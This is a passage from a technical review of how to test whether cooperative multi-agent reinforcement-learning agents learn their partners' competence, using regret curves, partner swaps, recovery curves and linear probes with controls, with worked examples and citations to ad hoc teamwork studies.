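A low average regret still doesn't show that the agent learns about its partners. Suppose half of all partners serve with a success rate of 0.9 and half with 0.3, and the ego agent serves with a success rate of 0.75. An agent that always serves by itself scores 0.75 on average. An oracle agent delegates only to the good servers and scores $(0.9 + 0.75)/2 = 0.825$. The agent that ignores its partners therefore gets 91% of the best possible score, and it will score just as well with any held-out partner who doesn't interfere. Ni and colleagues suspect that population training produces this kind of policy.

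The same ambiguity affects the *JaxAHT* benchmark. In the foraging game, a recurrent agent trained only on reward did as well as two agents with built-in partner models. The developers suggest that the recurrent agent may have been modelling its partners implicitly. It may instead have found a policy that works well with nearly every partner, and average scores do not show which explanation is right.

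What separates them is whether regret falls as the agent gains experience with a particular partner. In the example with two types of partner, where a partner succeeds with probability 0.8 at one job and 0.2 at the other, the expected regret at each assignment would be:

| Rule | 1st | 2nd | 4th | 6th | 12th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed assignment | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Recognising a memorised partner, familiar partner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
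| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Bayesian observer | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

If regret falls between the first and second assignments, the agent is not using a fixed assignment. Only a further fall after that rules out win-stay, lose-shift, so the tester should plot the whole curve and not just compare the start and end of the episode.

Regret can also fall for reasons unrelated to the partner. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the agent may be learning where the plates are, so the test should use a kitchen it knows from training. The kitchen's state also changes during an episode, since no soup is ready at the start, but this affects the best response too and mostly cancels out. Changing the partner partway through provides a further check, as it should raise regret again.

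A flat curve is easier to misread. An agent that already plays a best response has no room to improve, and one that identifies its partner within seconds will produce a flat curve if each point averages a whole episode. An agent that gathers information may do worse at first. *ConventionPlay* (2026) trains agents that sometimes deviate from a partner's habit to see whether the partner will follow them to a better one. With partners who stopped adapting almost immediately, these agents scored up to 5% less than the leading alternatives.

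Gathering information in this way is a useful sign that an agent is modelling its partner. In *NestRL* (2026), agents that did not know which recipe their partner was following delayed irreversible actions until the partner had committed to a recipe. When partners differed in capability, agents at a later stage of training learned to probe the partner and adjust to its reaction. A policy that suits every partner would gain nothing from waiting or probing. Waiting could still be a fixed habit, so the tester should check that the agent's later actions depend on what the partner revealed.

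### Sharper measures

Scores compress many decisions into one number. A tester who looks at the decisions themselves can rule out more of the rival rules.

A dose-response curve shows how the size of an effect depends on the size of its cause. The tester varies how well the partner serves, keeps everything else about it fixed, and records how often the agent sends it to serve. Suppose all the partners succeed at preparing half the time. The table compares the long-run behaviour of win-stay, lose-shift with that of an agent that has seen the partner try each job 5 or 20 times. This second agent picks the job with more successes, or chooses at random if they are equal.

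| Partner's success at serving | Win-stay, lose-shift | Record of 5 attempts at each job | Record of 20 attempts at each job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.08 | under 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.92 | over 0.99 |

A fixed assignment or the pot rule would produce a flat line. An agent that matches each newcomer to the most similar partner from training would produce a jump where the best match changes. But win-stay, lose-shift produces a smooth rise, so a smooth curve does not rule it out. The record-keeper's curve gets steeper with experience, while the curve for win-stay, lose-shift stays the same however long the agent has known the partner.

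The tester can then repeat the measurement with partners who succeed at preparing 80% of the time. An agent that gives work to whoever is better suited to it should send a partner to serve only if the partner succeeds at serving more than 80% of the time. If the agent still switches at 50%, it is judging serving alone and not comparing the two jobs.

Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, measured the division of work directly. A simulated robot and a simulated human tidied a flat together, and the robot had to infer which of 20 capabilities the human had, such as being able to pick up a plate. The human corrected the robot whenever its actions conflicted with the human's plan. Over five tasks, the share of corrected actions fell from about 75% to under 30% with a highly capable human, and to under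 5% with one who could do little. Some of the remaining corrections concerned only the order of the work, so the researchers also measured how far the two plans agreed on who should do what. Agreement passed 75% with the highly capable human and 95% with the less capable one.

Tisnikar and colleagues compared their method with two simpler rules. An optimistic robot assumed the human could do everything, and a pessimistic one assumed the human could do only what it had already seen them do. Both matched the human's plan less closely than the robot that inferred the human's capabilities. That robot is a planner whose designers specified in advance that capabilities exist and what each one affects, so its success supports the measures more than any claim about agents trained on reward.

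The pessimistic rule points to another test, which is whether the agent uses what it learned about a partner in one job to make a decision about another job. In the two-type example, the tester could have a partner only prepare, and arrange for it to fail eight out of ten attempts but succeed on the last. The agent, whose own success rate at serving is 0.6, then decides for the first time whether it or the partner should serve.

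As before, a Bayesian observer delegates, but an agent that keeps a separate success rate for each job does not. An agent using win-stay, lose-shift also does not delegate, because the partner succeeded last time and so keeps preparing.

The test is fair only if skill at one job predicted skill at the other in training.

### Unit tests for collaborative agents

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, had earlier tried to look beyond average scores in Overcooked by using unit tests, a method from software engineering. Each test puts the agent in a situation where the right behaviour is obvious and checks whether the agent manages it within a time limit. Some tests were difficult because of the state of the kitchen, such as a soup left on a counter, and others because of the partner, who might be carrying a soup and not give way. In two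 tests meant to require memory, the partner either stood still or moved at random, and the agent had to notice this and take over the partner's jobs.

None of the trained agents scored above 65% overall on the tests. Starting training episodes from situations in human games raised test scores but left average reward unchanged or lowered it.

The memory tests did not work as intended. A hand-designed planner with essentially no memory passed 75% of them, more than any of the recurrent agents. It may have picked the most useful open job, which is the right choice when a partner does nothing. A better design would pair each test with a second one that ends in the same scene but follows a period with a hard-working partner, so the agent should not take the job. An agent that responds only to the current scene would then fail at least one test in each pair.

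### A benchmark where agents hardly adapted

Two recent studies used curves over time to ask whether agents learn about their partners, and they reached opposite results.

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* introduces ICRL4AHT, a set of tests built on OvercookedV2. It examines sequence models, which are networks that choose each action based on a long record of past steps. These models can sometimes adapt to a new task from the record alone, without any change to their weights. The researchers trained ordinary agents from scratch with each of 80 learned partners and recorded their progress. One sequence model, Algorithm Distillation, learned to imitate the actions in these recordings, including the improvement over time. Another, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, learned to predict what the fully trained agent would have done.

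The test partners were hand-written and came from four families. The least helpful mainly kept track of the recipe, one kept to its own territory, one worked as if on an assembly line, and the most helpful did whatever seemed most useful at the moment. The researchers tested five versions of each family for 100 episodes. The table gives average scores, including those of a third model trained on the same recordings to maximise reward rather than to imitate actions.

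| Setting | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | Reward-trained model | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| Two new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

The paper's description of the models as often worse than random actions is accurate for the new kitchens but not for the familiar ones. In the six familiar kitchens, both imitation models scored below random in only one, where wrong deliveries gave them averages of −7.9 and −15.9. They matched or slightly beat random in the other five.

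Many of these scores depend more on the partner than on the agent. In four of the familiar kitchens, an agent that acted at random scored 35 to 40 points with the most helpful partners, and both imitation models scored 40. With the two least helpful families of partners, scores in the same kitchens were zero or slightly below. The paper gives no best-response scores for the hand-written partners, so it is unclear how much better any agent could have done with them.

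The curves show that scores hardly changed over the 100 episodes, and the difference between the first 20 and the last 20 was small on average. The same was true of larger models and a recurrent version. Records of up to 10,000 steps helped a little in some settings, and showing the models their partner's actions gave mixed results.

Hand-written partners are a severe test, so the researchers also tried held-out partners trained by reinforcement learning, like those used in training. Scores in familiar kitchens were moderately better, but the models still barely improved with experience. The hand-written partners' unfamiliar style therefore explains some of the low scores but not the lack of adaptation.

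### A game where agents did adapt

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studies the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each of 100 rounds, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. The players' interests partly conflict, so the other player here is an opponent.

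The researchers trained recurrent agents against simple opponents. Each opponent was defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The researchers drew new probabilities for every game and never gave them to the agent. When they tested the agents against particular fixed strategies, the agents moved to the best response within a single game. This happened both with a method that plans using a learned model of the game (ten training runs) and with a standard reward-based method (five runs).

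An agent that reacts only to the last round can do surprisingly well. Suppose it starts by defecting, defects again whenever its defection met cooperation, and otherwise cooperates. Against an opponent who always cooperates, it defects forever, which is best. Against tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, it settles into mutual cooperation from the fourth round, which is best in a long game. But it also keeps cooperating with an opponent who always defects. No fixed reply to the last round reaches the best response with all three, so this kind of experiment needs a wide range of test opponents to be convincing.

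Weis and colleagues also trained agents that played half their games against these simple opponents and half against another learning agent. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other, but they ended up defecting when the researchers told them at the start of each game what kind of opponent they faced. Having to infer the kind of opponent therefore changed what the agents learned to do. However, they inferred how the opponent reacts to being helped or exploited, not how well it does a job.

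### What may explain the difference

Weis and colleagues' agents trained against opponents drawn from a continuous range that included the test opponents. The ICRL4AHT models trained on recordings made with 80 partners, few enough to memorise. The test with held-out learned partners narrowed the gap between training and testing but did not give the models more partners to learn from.

The training also differed, in that the prisoner's dilemma agents learned by playing the game themselves, while the sequence models learned only from recordings of other agents. The recorded agents started out unable to cook, so much of their improvement came from learning to cook, not from adjusting to a partner. Training on reward made no difference in ICRL4AHT, but the reward-trained model learned from the same recordings and could never try its own ways of testing a partner.

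The prisoner's dilemma is much easier than the kitchen task. An agent sees its opponent's move and receives a reward after each round. In the kitchen, it sees only a small area and earns nothing until somebody delivers a soup, so it might learn something about its partner but still cook too badly to benefit.

The variety of partners and the chance to learn by playing seem the most likely causes, but neither study varied them separately. Like the agents of Weis and colleagues, the recurrent agents that Mon-Williams and colleagues tested learned by playing, so the failures in ICRL4AHT are only weak evidence against them.

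### How many partners and training runs

Five partners with 100 episodes each give 500 scores, but only five independent partners. Episodes with the same partner share whatever makes that partner easy or difficult. If average scores vary between partners with standard deviation $\sigma_P$, and scores with one partner vary between episodes with standard deviation $\sigma_E$, the standard error of the overall mean for $P$ partners and $E$ episodes each is

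$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_P^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{PE}}.$$

With both standard deviations at 10 points, this gives a standard error of 4.5 points for the example. Treating all 500 episodes as independent would give 0.63, about seven times too small. Running 10,000 episodes with each of the five partners would leave the standard error at 4.5, but using 50 partners with ten episodes each would reduce it to 1.5.

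ICRL4AHT correctly averages the episodes with each partner before calculating the spread across partners. However, the five versions of each family share most of their code, so conclusions about hand-written partners in general rest on four families. Tisnikar and colleagues collected 225 recordings of people playing Overcooked, but these came from only 15 participants, so the sample size for conclusions about people is 15.

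The same training method can also produce different agents from different random starts. In one of Weis and colleagues' experiments, pairs of agents trained with the standard method began to cooperate, then went back to defecting in some runs but not others. Testing one trained agent with many partners can therefore support conclusions about that agent, but evaluating the training method requires several runs.

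*JaxAHT* used five runs per method and calculated confidence intervals by resampling the results separately for each partner. These intervals show how much the score might change with new training runs and the same partners, but not how much it might change with different partners. When comparing two agents, a tester can reduce the uncertainty about different partners by pairing both agents with the same partners and analysing the difference in regret for each one, since a partner who is difficult for everyone affects both agents alike.

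## Swapping the partner while holding the rest fixed

An agent may treat two partners differently only because they leave the kitchen in different states. After 200 steps, a quick server has left the pots empty and the counters clear, while a slow one has left finished soups waiting. An agent that follows the pot rule will give different orders in these two kitchens, whoever is working in them. To rule this out, a tester can replace the partner partway through an episode and leave everything else unchanged.

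The question is what the agent would do from now on if, in the same kitchen and after the same history, somebody else were working beside it. A simulator makes this easy to answer. The tester pauses the episode at step $t$, saves the whole kitchen and the ego agent's hidden state, and runs two copies from that point. In one copy the old partner $\rho$ carries on. In the other a new partner $\rho'$ takes over on the same tile, with the same object in hand. If $h_t$ is everything that happened before the pause, the effect of the swap on the probability of action $a$, $k$ steps later, is

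$$\Delta_k(a) = P(a_{t+k} = a \mid h_t, \rho') - P(a_{t+k} = a \mid h_t, \rho).$$

The tester estimates each probability from many runs that start at the same saved point. If the new partner has a memory, that memory starts blank, and the partner may hesitate for a few steps. The old partner's memory should then start blank too, so that hesitation does not reveal the swap.

### No change before the evidence

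At the moment of the swap, the ego agent has the same observation and hidden state in both copies, so its action probabilities must be the same. They can differ only after the new partner takes an action that the old one would have taken more or less often. If they differ sooner, the agent has received an unintended cue, such as a different colour, an identity number in the observation or a hidden state that the simulator has reset.

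The size of the effect is also limited, because the agent's action probabilities in the two copies cannot differ by more than the total variation distance between the distributions of what it has observed. If the partners differ only in that one acts on 50% of steps and the other on 20%, no action probability can differ by more than 0.30 after one step or 0.39 after two. A larger difference means that a cue has leaked.

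Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison without forking episodes. They looked for kitchen states that an agent had reached with partners from early, middle and late stages of training, and skipped the first ten steps of each episode so that the agent had time to observe its partner. For each state $s$ they averaged the agent's action probabilities with each kind of partner $z$ and calculated

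$$I(A; Z \mid S = s) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{z} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(a \mid s, z)\,\|\,\bar{\pi}(a \mid s)\big),$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average over the three kinds and KL measures how far one distribution departs from another. If an agent took a soup itself 90% of the time with early partners, 50% with middle ones and 10% with late ones, and otherwise waited, the result would be 0.35 bits. A memoryless agent that saw the whole state would get zero apart from sampling error.

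For every agent in every kitchen, the real value was higher than shuffled partner labels could plausibly produce ($p < 0.001$). The agents' memories therefore affected what they did even when the visible state was the same. But the histories behind those memories differed in many ways, and partners from different stages of training differ in style as well as skill, so separating the effects of these differences takes more than one kind of swap.

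### Five swaps

**Opposite skills.** The agent works with a type 1 partner, who is good at preparing, until its assignments settle. The tester then forks the episode and, in one copy, replaces that partner with a type 2 partner, who is good at serving. An agent that tracks competence should move the new partner to serving after some failures. The kitchens in the two copies will also start to differ after the swap, so the tester should show recorded scenes from both to a comparison agent with no memory. Any difference in that agent's assignments comes from the kitchens alone.

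In the **equal skills, different style** control, the newcomer succeeds as often as the old partner at both jobs but walks the other way round and prefers the other pot. The ego agent may need to move differently but should keep the same job assignments. Without this control, an agent that changes its assignments after any disturbance would appear to track skill. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) applies the same logic to how language models rely on imperfect partners. It uses 36 pairs of controlled histories to test whether a model changes its reliance when the evidence warrants it and keeps it steady when the best action is the same.

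**Appearance crossed with skill.** The tester runs four versions of the test, combining either the old partner's habits or different ones with either the old partner's skills or the opposite ones. An agent that recognises memorised partners will assign jobs by habit, so it will keep giving preparation to a newcomer who is bad at it if they move like a partner who was good at it. An agent that tracks competence may also start by relying on habits if they predicted skill in training, but it should soon change its assignments based on how well the newcomer does.

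When a partner who has been serving well starts to fail, either the partner has changed or serving has become harder for everyone. Suppose the ego agent normally serves with a success rate of 0.60, and the harder version of the job cuts everyone's success rate to a quarter.

| | Serving as in training | Serving harder for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Partner serves well | Partner 0.80, agent 0.60: leave it to the partner | Partner 0.20, agent 0.15: leave it to the partner |
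| Partner serves badly | Partner 0.20, agent 0.60: take over | Partner 0.05, agent 0.15: take over |

The partner's success rate is 0.20 in two of the four versions, but the agent should take over in only one of them. An agent that compares the partner's recent record with a fixed idea of its own ability will take over in both. To get both right, it has to notice when its own attempts are failing too, so all four versions must give it occasional turns at serving.

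After a period with a type 2 partner, the agent is paired with either its original type 1 partner or a stranger with the same skills. If it starts assigning jobs correctly sooner with the original partner, it has retained information about that individual. Comparing the original partner's return only with its first appearance would not show this, because the agent has different evidence at the start of each.

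Some older methods for playing against opponents can serve as baselines. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes BPR+, which stores its model of an opponent when a drop in performance suggests the opponent has changed, and can reuse that model if the old strategy returns. Another method in the survey discards its models after every change and learns from scratch, so it should gain nothing from having faced an opponent before.

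### The recovery curve

How quickly should an agent recover from an opposite-skill swap? In the two-type example, suppose a partner has prepared successfully six times in a row, and a type 2 partner then takes over without warning. Every rule that learned from those successes will assign the new partner to prepare, although that partner succeeds at preparing with probability 0.2.

A win-stay, lose-shift agent needs only one outcome, and assigns the right job with probability 0.8 from the next round onwards.

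A Bayesian observer that assumes its partner never changes has far more to unlearn. After the six successes, its odds in favour of type 1 stand at $4^6 = 4{,}096$ to 1. With the new partner, an outcome cancels one of those six observations with probability 0.8 and adds another with probability 0.2. The balance therefore falls by $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ per round on average, and the expected time to reach even odds is

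$$\frac{6}{0.6} = 10 \text{ rounds}.$$

An observer that expects changes recovers sooner. Suppose it believes that the partner's type reverses between rounds with probability $h$. Before each outcome it pulls its odds $O$ in favour of type 1 towards even,

$$O' = \frac{(1-h)\,O + h}{(1-h) + h\,O},$$

and then multiplies or divides by four as before. With $h = 0.05$, six successes leave the odds at only 56 to 1. One failure at preparing lowers them to 3.6 to 1, and another to 0.76 to 1, at which point the observer sends the newcomer to serve.

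The table shows the probability that each rule assigns the right job in a given round after the swap. The last row is for an observer that learns its partner is new but not the partner's type, so it starts again from even odds.

| Rule | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 7th | 11th | 16th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Bayesian, assumes a fixed partner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
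| Bayesian, expects changes | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Bayesian, told of the swap | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |

The rule that uses the least information about its partner recovers fastest from an unannounced swap, and for 15 rounds it stays ahead of the observer that assumes a fixed partner. Fast recovery alone is therefore not evidence that an agent models its partner. Nor does slow recovery count against a partner model, especially if the agent trained with a single partner per episode and so had no reason to expect a change.

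The curve's final level is more informative. Win-stay, lose-shift never gets above 0.80, so an agent that settles at 0.90 or more must be using more than the last outcome.

The tester can also vary how long the agent worked with the old partner. The delay for win-stay, lose-shift is always one round. For an observer that assumes a fixed partner, $T$ rounds with the old partner leave an average balance of $0.6T$ observations, which takes about $T$ rounds to undo. If the observer expects changes at a rate of 0.05, its odds never exceed about 57 to 1, so the delay grows at first and then levels off. A delay that grows with time spent with the old partner shows that the agent has been accumulating a record.

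That record could still be about the job, not the partner, since success rates that an agent carries over between partners also become harder to shift. The best evidence that the agent models competence is a curve that starts to move only after the newcomer's results differ, takes longer after a longer acquaintance with the old partner, ends above the win-stay level, and stays flat when only the newcomer's style is different. The harder-job test must then show that the record follows the partner.

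### Agents with a built-in way to notice change

Most experiments with changing partners have varied the partner's goal, habits or strategy, but not its competence. They are still useful for checking whether real agents produce these curves.

In *Ad Hoc Teamwork with Behavior Switching Agents*, Ravula, Alkoby and Stone (2019) describe the problem with assuming that a partner's behavior is fixed. Two hunters on a grid had to seize the same stationary prey, and one of them sometimes changed its target. An agent that kept updating a single set of beliefs about that target took many steps to adjust after a change. Ravula and colleagues therefore trained a network to detect changes from how well each possible target explained the teammate's recent moves. Whenever the network detected a change, the agent's earlier evidence was cleared.

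The network was 88% accurate when given the last 20 steps, but only 22% when given the last ten. It checked for a change at the middle of this window, so the 20-step version had to wait ten steps after each change. With windows of 14 steps or fewer, the team took longer to finish than when the agent ignored the possibility of change, so expecting change helps only if the agent can tell a real change from a run of odd moves.

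Rewards can also reveal a change of partner. In *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (2024), an agent played ten episodes of a partially observable version of Overcooked and got new partners after the fifth. It succeeded 43.5% of the time, compared with 55.3% when its partners stayed the same. Two other agents succeeded about 12% of the time with changing partners. The agent relied on a hand-written rule to detect the switch rather than learning to do so. The rule monitored its rewards and cleared its record of past play when they suggested a change, so the drop in success was small partly because of the designers' work.

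Reward is a poor signal of a switch when it is rare, as in a kitchen that rewards only finished soups. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) makes this objection to BPR+ and proposes detecting a switch from the opponent's actions instead. In *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (2026), a robot shares a workspace with another agent whose behaviour may switch once at an unknown time. The robot estimates both the other agent's current type and the probability that the agent has just switched. The paper argues that safety depends on detection in the worst plausible conditions, which an average recovery curve would not show.

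*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* gives the clearest example of the slow curve, in a test where the partner changed halfway through an Overcooked episode. An earlier paper on the same system, *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), attributes the failure of the version without weight-sharing to a bias towards the original partner that it could not overcome. That version behaves like the observer that assumes a fixed partner and has already seen hundreds of steps of evidence. Weight-sharing has much the same effect as $h$ in the example above.

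### Agents that learned to adapt

*Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2021) tested recurrent agents with no built-in detector. In one game, both players scored a point if they pulled the same lever out of five, and each partner repeated its own fixed sequence of five pulls. In the other, a speaker saw which of five landmarks held a reward and sent a signal to a listener, who had to choose that landmark. Each partner had a private code. The agents trained with 60 partners, one per 50-step episode, and were tested with 60 others.

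Agents that received the previous reward and their own previous action as inputs averaged about 35 out of 50 points in both games. Agents that did not receive the reward scored below the 10 points that random choices would earn. Charakorn and colleagues conclude that the reward signal is necessary for cooperative skill to emerge. It is necessary in these games because the reward is the agent's only evidence about its partner. In the lever game, for instance, the agent's observation contains only the time step. An agent that can watch its partner at work may not need the reward as an input.

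The agents with the reward input also adapted when the partner changed several times within an episode, which had never happened in training. But in the signalling game, they adapted to later partners much more slowly than to the first. Episode length can't explain the slowdown, since they performed steadily for 500 steps with a single partner. Charakorn and colleagues suspect that the agents had learned to treat a blank hidden state as a sign of a new partner, and the hidden state was not blank after a swap. The same delay would occur if the agents had to outweigh old evidence about the previous partner. Varying the time spent with the first partner would help separate the two explanations, because the delay should grow steadily with that time only if old evidence causes it. The lever game showed no such slowdown, so one training method can produce different recovery curves in different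 tasks.

A limited memory can also produce recovery after a partner switch. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) trained a sequence model whose memory holds only its last five episodes. They let it play with one partner in the Coordination Ring kitchen, switched to another, and counted the episodes until it scored as much as it would have without the switch. One partner avoided standing still, another preferred it, and a third avoided picking up dishes.

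| Pair of partners | Episodes to recover, in the order named | In reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Active, still | 6 | 5 |
| Active, dish-averse | 6 | 2 |
| Still, dish-averse | 2 | 1 |

After five episodes with the new partner, the record contains nothing about the old one. Recoveries that took five or six episodes may therefore reflect only the old episodes dropping out of the record, so they are a poor test of whether the model can weigh new evidence against old. Shorter recoveries need another explanation, such as the model recognising the change or its behaviour with the old partner already suiting the new one. A swap between two partners who call for the same response would show how much of the quick recovery requires no adaptation.

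### When competence itself changes

Tisnikar and colleagues report that their capability-estimating robot adapts when its partner's capabilities change. The robot keeps a pool of guesses that fitted the partner's behaviour in past tasks and estimates each capability from the whole pool. Guesses from before a change stay in the pool. Like the observer that assumes a fixed partner, the robot should therefore adapt more slowly the longer it worked with the partner before the change.

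*Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues, 2026) measured the downside of such a record in language-model agents. The agents played 50 rounds of simple games with a scripted player, which had one probability of cooperating and another, its competence, of carrying out its chosen action successfully. One version of the agent rated the scripted player's traits and kept the ratings in view, while the other version only reasoned about past rounds. After round 25, the scripted player's traits switched, for example from competent to incompetent. The table shows how accurately each version judged competence, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms.

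| Game | Agent | No switch | After a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, where the players' interests align | No trait ratings | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Stag hunt | Trait ratings | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | No trait ratings | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Trait ratings | 0.89 | 0.43 |

In the stag hunt, the agent with an explicit record of its partner's competence did worse after the switch than the agent without one, and took longer to find the best action. Abdurahman and colleagues attribute this to their instructions, which told the agent to look for dominant patterns instead of isolated events. In the prisoner's dilemma, the record still helped after the switch. So an agent known to have a partner model may recover faster or slower than one without, depending on the task and on how the model weighs old evidence.

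An agent may also detect that its partner has changed before it acts on the change. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, studied language-model agents in Overcooked whose actions last many steps, and who often finish an outdated plan after their partner has visibly switched to something else. They define a "belief-action gap" as the share of all decisions in which the agent's estimate of its partner is right but its own action does not complement what the partner is doing. The gap became much smaller when the agent interrupted its plan as soon as the partner's actions contradicted its estimate. On a recovery curve based on behaviour alone, this delay would look like slow learning. To avoid this, a tester can start counting at the agent's first free choice after the swap, leaving out the steps it spends finishing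 an earlier job.

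## Decoding competence from hidden states

Swapping an agent's partner reveals what the agent has learned only if the agent then behaves differently. If its behavior stays the same, the agent may have an estimate of the partner's competence that doesn't affect the current task, or it may have no estimate. A tester can look for the estimate directly by training a probe to predict the partner's competence from the agent's hidden state.

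### How a linear probe works

The tester freezes the trained agent's weights and has the agent play with many partners with preset traits. The tester saves the agent's hidden state $h_t$, typically a hundred or more numbers, at every time step and labels it with the partner's trait, such as "fast server" or "slow server", without ever giving the agent the label.

A linear probe computes a score for each possible label by multiplying every number in the hidden state by a weight and adding up the results. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

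$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(A h_t + b).$$

Each row of $A$ holds the weights for one label, $b$ adds a constant to each score, and softmax makes the scores positive and scales them to sum to 1. Scores of 2 for "fast" and 0 for "slow" become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

The tester fits $A$ and $b$ to the labels in a training set, then measures accuracy on a test set. All the states from one episode have to go into the same set. Hidden states change little from one step to the next, so a probe trained on step 100 of an episode can label step 101 correctly just because the two states are nearly the same.

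Testers often train a separate probe for each time step and plot accuracy against time. Accuracy should be at chance at the first step, because the agent has not yet observed its partner. The corridor probe of Yamin and colleagues was likewise at chance until the agent had tried an arm. Accuracy should then rise no faster than the evidence allows. In the example with two types of partner, a probe that is right more than 80% of the time after one outcome, or more than 90% after three, must be using information other than outcomes.

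If the probe is accurate, the hidden state contains information about the partner's speed that a weighted sum can extract. The agent's own layers also compute weighted sums, so the policy could easily use this information, but the probe's accuracy does not show that the policy does so.

### What an untrained network passes on

Even a recurrent network with random weights retains some information about what a partner did, so the control is to train the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. The copy should receive the trained agent's recorded inputs, since a random policy choosing its own actions would mostly bump into counters and see little of its partner's work.

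Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, used a randomised network as a control when probing for chess rating, a trait close to competence. The trained networks learned to predict the next character in records of chess games, and a linear probe classified players as rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time with the larger trained network and 69.3% with a randomised one. Training therefore accounts for about 21 percentage points of accuracy, roughly half of the probe's margin over chance. When the probe predicted the rating itself, the average error was 150 points with the trained network and 215 with a random one. Most players' ratings lay between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor guess came fairly close.

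Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues applied the control to opponent modelling. They trained linear probes on 1,600 episodes to identify which opponent an agent was facing and tested them on 400 others. In all three games, probes did better on the embeddings learned by MIX than on those of an untrained encoder. In the small poker game, probes on the untrained encoder stayed near chance, so nearly all the decodable information there came from training.

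A probe can also score about the same before and after training. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports probing a language model for properties of a board game before and after reinforcement learning. The probe for the strategic situation on the board scored 0.686 before reinforcement learning and 0.684 after it, where 0.5 is chance. Someone who tested only the trained model might have attributed the whole result to reinforcement learning.

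### Clues in plain view

A trained network may also encode visible facts that correlate with skill, such as how many dishes the partner has served or how many soups are on the counter. It may encode them more faithfully than an untrained network does, because those facts matter for cooking.

*IRumAI* (Mohan, 2026) uses a linear probe to predict an opponent's 13 hidden cards from the hidden states of a network trained to play Indian rummy. The 13 cards that the probe ranked most likely included 47.2% of the opponent's hand, compared with 37.3% for a card-counting rule that treated all unseen cards as equally likely. Mohan concludes that the network learned to extract information from the opponent's past moves. But the network's input already lists the cards that the opponent has taken from the face-up pile, and the opponent must still hold any that it hasn't discarded. The card-counting rule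 ignores this list, so a linear probe trained on the network's raw input would have been a fairer control.

Elapsed time can also mislead a probe. If every test episode starts with a good preparer and switches to a good server halfway through, a probe trained on all time steps together can succeed by detecting the time step rather than the partner's competence. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models, where states from earlier in a chain of reasoning were more likely to be labeled "success". Its control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves the effect of position but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 main probes outperformed this control.

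The ego agent's own past commands are easier to overlook. In the two-type example, a win-stay, lose-shift agent's latest command predicts the partner's type with 80% accuracy from the second assignment on. The tester can train a control probe on the commands alone, or assign jobs at random while recording so that the commands contain no information about the partner.

Subtracting the control's accuracy from the main probe's is not always the right comparison. Suppose the soups on the counter reveal the speed of half the partners, and the hidden state reveals the speed of only the other half. Each probe gets its own half right and guesses the rest, so both score 0.75 and the difference is zero. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving one probe the visible facts $B$ together with the hidden state, and another probe the visible facts alone:

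$$\mathrm{Perf}([B; h]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; 0]).$$

Here the first probe scores 1.00 and the second 0.75, so the hidden state adds 0.25 to what anyone could see.

### Partners the probe has met before

A probe can also succeed by recognising individual partners. If partner 17 is a fast server and appears in both the training and test sets, the probe can learn to label the hidden states typical of partner 17 as "fast". Splitting the data by episode doesn't prevent this. Mon-Williams and colleagues, for instance, tested their speed probes on new episodes, but with partners from the probes' training set. To rule out recognition, all of a partner's episodes have to go into the same set.

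In an invented example, there are 40 partners, half of them fast servers, and 20 episodes with each. The tester trains the probe on 16 episodes per partner and tests it on the other four. The probe's accuracy is 0.80 for the trained agent and 0.62 for an untrained network, and a probe given only visible correlates scores 0.58. The trained agent beats the strongest control, the untrained network, by 0.18, which is much less than the 0.30 by which it beats chance.

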